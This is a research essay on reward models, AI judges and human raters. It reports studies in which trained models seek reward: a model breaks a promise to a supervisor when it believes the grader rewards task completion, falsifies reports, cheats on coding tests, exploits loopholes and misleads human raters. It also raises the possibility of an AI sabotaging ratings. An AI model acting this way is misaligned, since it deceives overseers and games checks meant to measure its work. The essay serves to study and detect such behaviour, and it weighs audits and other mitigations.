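In these studies, training exploited a judge's errors, but the model may not have represented the judge. A more capable model can learn that something grades its work and act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

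In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader's wishes or its developer's by changing what it believes about them. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies behave differently, the difference shows whose wishes the model follows.

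Many of the tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions of the model more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a made-up European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed much less over the training run. The trend toward the grader was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others, and the researchers don't know why.

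In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. It would therefore have scored better than the earlier version on a test that was clearly grading honesty. The gap between the two conditions also widened in a second test, about falsifying reports.

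These results all come from unfinished versions with no safety training. The invented documents may also have had side effects, since they made the early version more honest in both conditions. But the method identified the right authority in most tests on models the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular one. It also picked out a model that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. That model's style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

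Other evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. The evaluation group METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested the same way. OpenAI has described elaborate reasoning about tests late in capability training, some of it mistaken about what the test rewarded.

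The reason this should grow is less certain, but it may be that working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every training task, while most other tricks work in only a few. In a toy model from the forum post *Physics of RL*, more varied training made reward-seeking more likely to take over, which fits this explanation.

### Can training exploit human raters too?

Human raters can also fail when a model is trained to score well with them. Gao's team cites a 2017 experiment in which a robotic hand trained on people's feedback learned only to look as if it had grasped a ball.

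In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of training models to score well on tasks with known answers. They trained language models with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, then asked people to judge 250 answers from before training and 250 from after. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it.

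| Task | Change in people's approval | People's errors before | People's errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before, but people approved of them more often. Guessing on the reading questions would give a 50% error rate, so people in the second row ended up doing worse than chance. They also accepted far more of the wrong answers, with the share rising from 41% to 65% under the reward model for this task.

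The people weren't part of the training. The language models had adapted to an automatic score that imitated human judgment, and what they learned also worked on people. With more time the raters would have caught more errors, but raters who label thousands of answers usually have similar time limits. The models were also small by today's standards, but newer models write answers that are harder to check.

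The choice between raters and reward models therefore depends partly on which fails later and whether anyone notices. Wen and colleagues argue that an automatic score is easier to exploit, because training uses it directly, but that exploiting it is less harmful, because people can recognise the bad answers and reject them. A reward model will probably fail first, but a person who reads a sample of answers may well notice. Raters may remain reliable for longer, but when they fail, the bad answers look good to the people whose job is to spot them. In this experiment, the researchers could see the failure only because they had answers from experts who had no time limit, and a full set of tests for each program.

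### When people know the formula

People adapt to scoring rules too. If a university admits students by a published sum of grades and test scores, an applicant can choose easier courses or pay for coaching. Either raises the total without necessarily making the applicant a better student. The formula predicted well when students chose their courses for other reasons.

The clearest measurements come from taxation, where research cited by Wang and his co-authors shows that taxpayers' incomes cluster at the points where the tax rate changes, and that firms cluster just below the size at which enforcement becomes stricter. Wang's team looked for the same pattern in a language model during training. An automatic check examined any answer on which two reward models disagreed by more than a set limit. Slightly more answers than expected, 3.7%, fell just below that limit, compared with 0.1% when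 the checks were random. The difference could be due to chance.

How much people can adapt to a rule depends on what it counts. A prisoner can't change the offence he was imprisoned for, so that part of Burgess's score would still have been predictive after publication. But he could take a job to improve his score, and the job might make him less likely to offend again. A student who studies for an admissions test also learns something. Likewise, the early gains from training on a reward model are mostly real.

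An applicant has only a few attempts, though, and each takes time or money, while each main training run in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* scored about 307,000 answers. Keeping the formula secret would make it harder for an applicant to adapt, but not for a model in training, because every score reveals something about how the judge works.

### Fresh labels and random checks

If a reward model fails on answers unlike those it learned from, the obvious remedy is to collect new labels on the answers the language model gives now, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao's team worked out what this should achieve. If *k* reward models in turn each cover an equal part of the distance *d*, the final gold score rises by:

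β × *d* × log *k*

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, so it must fail at some point. Fresh labels also can't remove the raters' own errors.

A better reward model helps from the start. In the 2026 experiments, reward models picked the best of 64 answers. On average, 42% of the gain in score did not reflect better quality when the reward models had learned from 5,000 pairs, compared with 17% when they had learned from 80,000.

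A developer can also have a more reliable but more expensive judge check some of the answers during training. Wang and colleagues tested this by choosing answers at random, replacing their scores with the more reliable judge's scores, and subtracting a penalty if the original score had been much too high. They kept the average penalty constant, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. AI judges then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model.

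| Answers checked | Relative size of penalty | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones, perhaps partly because a few heavily penalised answers can dominate a training step. Checking suspicious answers worked about as well per check as checking random ones, and random checks kept the amount of checking fixed.

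### Several reward models

Two judges with different errors are harder to exploit than one. Averaging the scores of the judge in the best-of-16 example with those of a second, equally good judge raises the gain in quality from 1.41 to 1.56 standard deviations if their errors are independent. If their errors correlate at .56, the figure Hossain and colleagues found for three leading AI judges, the gain rises only to 1.47.

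Some developers use the lower of two reward models' scores instead of the average, so that an answer has to score well with both. Neither method catches a fault that both models reward. Earlier studies found that groups of reward models reduce overoptimisation without eliminating it. When Wang's team used the lower score from two reward models of different families, the trained model won only 61.4% of comparisons with the starting model, a lower rate than with one reward model and no checks.

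### Limits on drift

Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. This keeps its answers closer to the ones the reward model learned from. In Gao's experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the best quality the model could reach at a given distance, but it kept training from running far past the peak. This is useful because a developer without gold scores doesn't know where the peak is.

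The usual penalty, based on KL divergence, can also fail. Kwa and his co-authors proved that if errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can push its average score as high as one likes while its measured drift stays close to zero. It does this by giving normal answers almost always and an absurdly overrated one very occasionally. A 2025 paper by Cassidy Laidlaw showed that a different measure, chi-squared divergence, does limit the gap between score and quality, provided the two are correlated to begin with. This measure heavily penalises any answer that becomes vastly more likely than before, so it also stops the model from learning to do things that it almost never did at the start.

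### Verifiable rewards

A model trained against a direct check, such as a set of unit tests, has no raters' opinions to imitate. If the check covers everything the developer wants, a higher score means a better result. A proof checker is therefore a safer training target than a judge's opinion of a proof, as long as the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

Few checks are that complete. The programming reward in Wen's study was a direct check, but a program only had to pass the two simplest tests for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and training on the two simplest barely increased the share of programs that passed the full set. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four kinds of training environment with hidden loopholes, and found that they often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A developer can add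 tests and keep some of them out of training. A gap between the results on the two sets then gives an early warning of such exploitation.

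## Which judgments should stay with people?

People should keep the judgments they demonstrably make better than the model, and they should decide what the model is for. People may outperform the model on fewer judgments than Meehl's broken leg example suggests, because a language model can sometimes account for a fact that nobody told it to look for. Sending an AI's least certain cases to people raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points in one experiment but added almost nothing in a broader one.

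### A broken leg for an AI judge

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot what to take for a stomach complaint, and it names a suitable drug that the regulator withdrew last week. The answer also gives the right dose, lists the side effects and explains when to see a doctor, so it meets every item on the rubric. An AI judge trained last year gives it full marks.

If a model judge approves an answer that recommends a drug, a pharmacist who has read the regulator's notice withdrawing that drug should override it. The withdrawal passes Meehl's four tests: anyone can confirm it, it almost certainly makes the answer wrong, it does so regardless of the rest of the answer, and the reason doesn't depend on a doubtful theory. A reviewer who fails the same answer because it seems subtly uncaring has a weaker case for overriding the judge, much like a psychologist who senses hidden hostility in a patient.

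The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a judge that hasn't learned the latest COVID-19 guidelines picks an outdated answer. Retraining the judge is expensive and can make it lose older knowledge. Adding the regulator's notice to the judge's instructions is cheaper, and the pharmacist then has to report the withdrawal only once.

A rubric can also omit a harm, so a travel plan might meet every criterion and still include a stranger's home address. A developer might also test a model judge on short essays and then use it to grade a new kind of output, such as a record of 500 actions by an AI agent.

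Dawes's formulas could not have caught anything like this, because a weighted sum of grades and test scores takes no account of a forged transcript. A language model reads the whole answer, so it might flag the printed address even though no criterion mentions it, and with a search tool it might find the regulator's notice. A developer therefore can't assume that people will catch more of these faults than the judge does. The developer can test this by planting some in a few hundred answers and comparing how many the people and the judge catch.

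### Rare and unfamiliar cases

Reward models can do very badly on unfamiliar material. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites a leading reward model that picked the better answer in only 46.6% of the hardest pairs in the RM-Bench test, where guessing would score 50%. These pairs test whether a model can detect small differences in content despite differences in style. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before judging, was right on 78.9% of them.

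The researchers then built a reward model that also estimates how different each pair is from its training data. They sent the most unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1 and used the reward model for the rest. This improved accuracy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. A case that is too unfamiliar for a reward model can therefore go to a better model, and asking a person is worthwhile only if that person would judge the case more accurately than the better model.

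Stronger models also do worse on rare cases than on common ones. *ASP2LJ* (2025) reports this for models that predict court rulings, but adds that rare cases puzzle human judges too. A drop in the model's accuracy isn't enough reason to hand a case to a person, who may do even worse.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Developers who use both people and models still have to decide in advance whose verdict counts in which cases, because the two will sometimes disagree. Grove and Meehl used the example of dental school admissions to answer clinicians who hoped to use both formulas and their own judgment. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well and the committee predicts that he will do badly, the school can't both admit and reject him.

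A common method is to let the AI decide when it is confident and ask people otherwise. The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate:

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested giving people the judgments an AI was least confident about. The study, at Google DeepMind, used 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. High-quality raters had already established which sentences were accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed with the most common one. When that share was 62% or less, a majority vote of people recruited online decided instead. This happened for 280 sentences (14.6%). People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on those, which raised overall accuracy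 by about 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8).

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same idea on a much wider range of questions, from graduate-level science to spotting deception by an AI. GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, and more than 420 people recruited online answered the questions.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu, Dahmani and colleagues |
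|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Cases divided by confidence | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI on its least confident cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on the same cases | 71.3% | 28.4% |

The gain of 0.4 points in the second study amounts to about four questions out of 952, which could easily be chance. The last two rows of the table explain most of the difference between the studies. The sentences the AI was uncertain about were cases that people could settle by looking something up, whereas the mixed questions it was uncertain about were mostly hard ones, which people found even harder than the AI did.

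Better routing of questions between people and the AI could still help. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the mixed questions, so a system that always picked the right answer when they disagreed would have scored 8.9 points higher than the AI alone. But the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong, and on the three deception tests its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Routing could have helped on two of those tests, because people and the AI noticed different things. In one, people were better at spotting attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats.

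Both studies used ordinary online workers, so they don't show how much experts could add. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain will probably be slightly smaller on new sentences.

### Showing people the AI's work

A developer can give people the AI's opinion and let them decide, instead of dividing the cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

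On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
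|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. Goldberg's finding that clinicians who saw his formula still did worse than it is consistent with this. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference on average. Combining people with AI worked better for creating something than for choosing between options, but grading usually involves choosing. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so there are probably now more tasks like spotting fake hotel reviews, where AI does better alone than with a person.

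What people see matters more in some newer experiments. Jain and colleagues showed groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the 280 uncertain sentences. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, against 69.3% for unaided raters. They did better than unaided raters when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right (86%, against 71.3% unaided) but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

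Using the majority vote of raters who saw the quotations raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may be due to practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more experience, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% over the full set of sentences. In that round, the quotations made no clear difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than showing them nothing.

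Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but where it was wrong the rise was only 5.3 points, which could be chance. People mostly gained by adopting good suggestions, which a developer could have taken directly from the AI.

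CriticGPT, a 2024 model that points out faults in other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but Jain and colleagues report that here, too, people working with the model did no better than the model alone.

Collecting the verdicts of people and models separately and then combining them may work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and models made different mistakes. This approach avoids having to decide whom to trust in a particular case, but it requires paying for several diagnoses of every patient.

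### How to audit an AI judge

A developer who lets an AI judge do most of the grading needs to know when the judge is wrong. Checking only the answers on which the judge and a human rater disagree misses every mistake they share, though it looks efficient because one of them must be wrong whenever their pass-or-fail verdicts differ.

Suppose both grade 10,000 answers, and each is wrong on 1,000:

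| | Rater right | Rater wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge right | 8,600 | 400 |
| AI judge wrong | 400 | 600 |

The judge and the human rater disagree on 800 of the 10,000 answers. A developer who checks only those 800 will find 400 of the judge's mistakes and may conclude that it is wrong 4% of the time. The true figure is 10%, because the judge and the rater both graded another 600 answers wrongly. For example, both may approve an answer that recommends a withdrawn drug because neither knows about the withdrawal.

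To find shared mistakes, the developer also has to check a random sample of the 9,200 answers on which they agree. A sample of 300 would contain about 20 shared mistakes, which suggests about 600 in total, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 350 to 850. Scaling the 20 mistakes up to all 9,200 answers gives an overall error rate of about 10%. Pooling the two sets of checks without scaling would overstate the rate at 38%, or 420 mistakes in 1,100 answers.

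People and AI can very often get the same questions wrong. In the data from Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, people were also wrong on roughly 70% of the questions the AI got wrong. Some of these shared mistakes would still show up as disagreements, because not every question was multiple choice and two wrong answers can differ.

The checker needs something that the judge and the rater lacked, such as more time or a current list of withdrawn drugs. The checker should also grade before seeing the judge's verdict, because people in the same study tended to fix on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. DeShong and colleagues propose a final test of this kind for judges of an AI tutor for dental hygienists, though they haven't carried it out. Experts would grade the tutor's answers without seeing the judges' scores, and a judge would pass if its agreement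 with the experts was indistinguishable from their agreement with each other. A poor judge could pass that test if the sample of answers was too small to reveal the difference.

When people override the judge, they need to keep the kind of record Meehl wanted from clinicians and add their reason, so that someone can score the override later, for example once a second pharmacist has checked the drug. The random sample is also needed, because a log of overrides can show how often people were wrong to step in, but not how often they failed to step in when they should have.

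The reasons can also help improve the rubric. Grove and Meehl suggested that a clinic could record its case conferences, collect the facts that staff cite for and against a decision, and use them to build a formula. A developer could similarly turn a reason that keeps proving right into a new criterion. The audit also has to continue, because raters improve, models change, and a cut-off for sending cases to people may stop working well.

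### Choosing what to look for

Meehl and Dawes left people to choose what to look for and code what they observed, so that a formula could combine the results. AI judges now do much of that coding when they mark each criterion in a rubric as met or unmet.

AI also gathers some of the evidence. The DeepMind system broke each sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence and selected quotations. People then combined that evidence to reach a verdict, which reverses Dawes's arrangement. Their verdicts were better than the AI's, but the researchers had chosen these cases because the AI couldn't settle on an answer.

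On other tasks the AI looked for the wrong things. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and give people those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages but had no effect on any of the three deception tests. The AI had divided the conversations by topic, so its smaller questions covered subjects such as the gardening advice, and none covered whether the assistant giving the advice was behaving suspiciously. These figures are rough because the tests averaged only about 15 questions each.

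A person who knew what the test was for would probably have asked that question. A developer can add it to the AI's instructions for next time, but only after someone notices it is missing. Reading a sample of rubrics before training starts is therefore a good use of an expert's time, even if a model wrote them all.

### Setting the goal

People also have to decide what counts as a good result. Dawes gave the example of a graduate school that wants students who will achieve "professional self-actualization". Nobody had a precise definition of this, and even with one the school would have to wait 20 years to measure it. Dawes was still willing to predict it from test scores, past grades and letters of recommendation, but the school couldn't use the formula to decide whether it was the right goal.

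AI can help people work out what they want. A forum post also called *Human-AI Complementarity* suggests a way to write a constitution, a document setting out how a model should behave. Carefully chosen people would first discuss a series of questions. An AI would turn their answers into a draft and show what it would mean in different situations. The people would then criticise the draft, and their objections might reveal an exception they had forgotten to mention or a value the AI had missed.

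This is only a proposal, but its order is sensible because people say what they think before they see a draft. Jain and colleagues argue that we will have to keep asking people, because their values change and a model can't predict with certainty what they would want in a completely new situation.

### Expertise and accountability

Recht warns that when mechanical rules are widely used, practitioners who keep deferring to an app lose their expertise and, because following rules is drudgery, become complacent. A comparison of accuracy leaves out these harms, so a developer may have reason not to hand over every judgment that a model makes better. The pharmacist can catch the withdrawn drug only if she still reads some of the answers and knows her subject.

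Recht gives no measurements of this loss of skill, but it is plausible. The DeepMind raters became much more accurate with practice, and the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County who caught faulty scores had learned to screen calls before the scores were introduced. A developer could preserve some of this skill by having people grade the random audit sample without the model's help, which the audit requires anyway. That might keep a small team in practice, but it wouldn't train new pharmacists, who learn mainly by doing the work the model would take over.

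Accountability is a separate worry. If a patient takes the withdrawn drug, somebody should have to explain why the system approved the answer, and a reward model can't. Recht objects that automated systems take discretion away from doctors and judges. Jain and colleagues warn that a more capable AI might learn to sabotage the ratings it gives. People can be dishonest too, but institutions have long experience guarding against that.

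Some clinicians raised a related objection, that it was unethical to use a formula nobody had tested on their own patients. Grove and Meehl found this strange, because these clinicians made grave decisions every day without counting how often they were right. By the same standard, a rater who approves thousands of grades isn't accountable in any useful sense if nobody checks how often they are right. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected suggest that when the AI is the better judge, giving such a rater the last word on every case will usually make the results worse.

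A developer can instead make a named person responsible for the judge as a whole. That person would approve the rubric, read the audit and be able to stop using the judge. Someone would then be accountable for the withdrawn drug, but this doesn't fully answer Recht's objection, because nobody with discretion would look at most of the cases.
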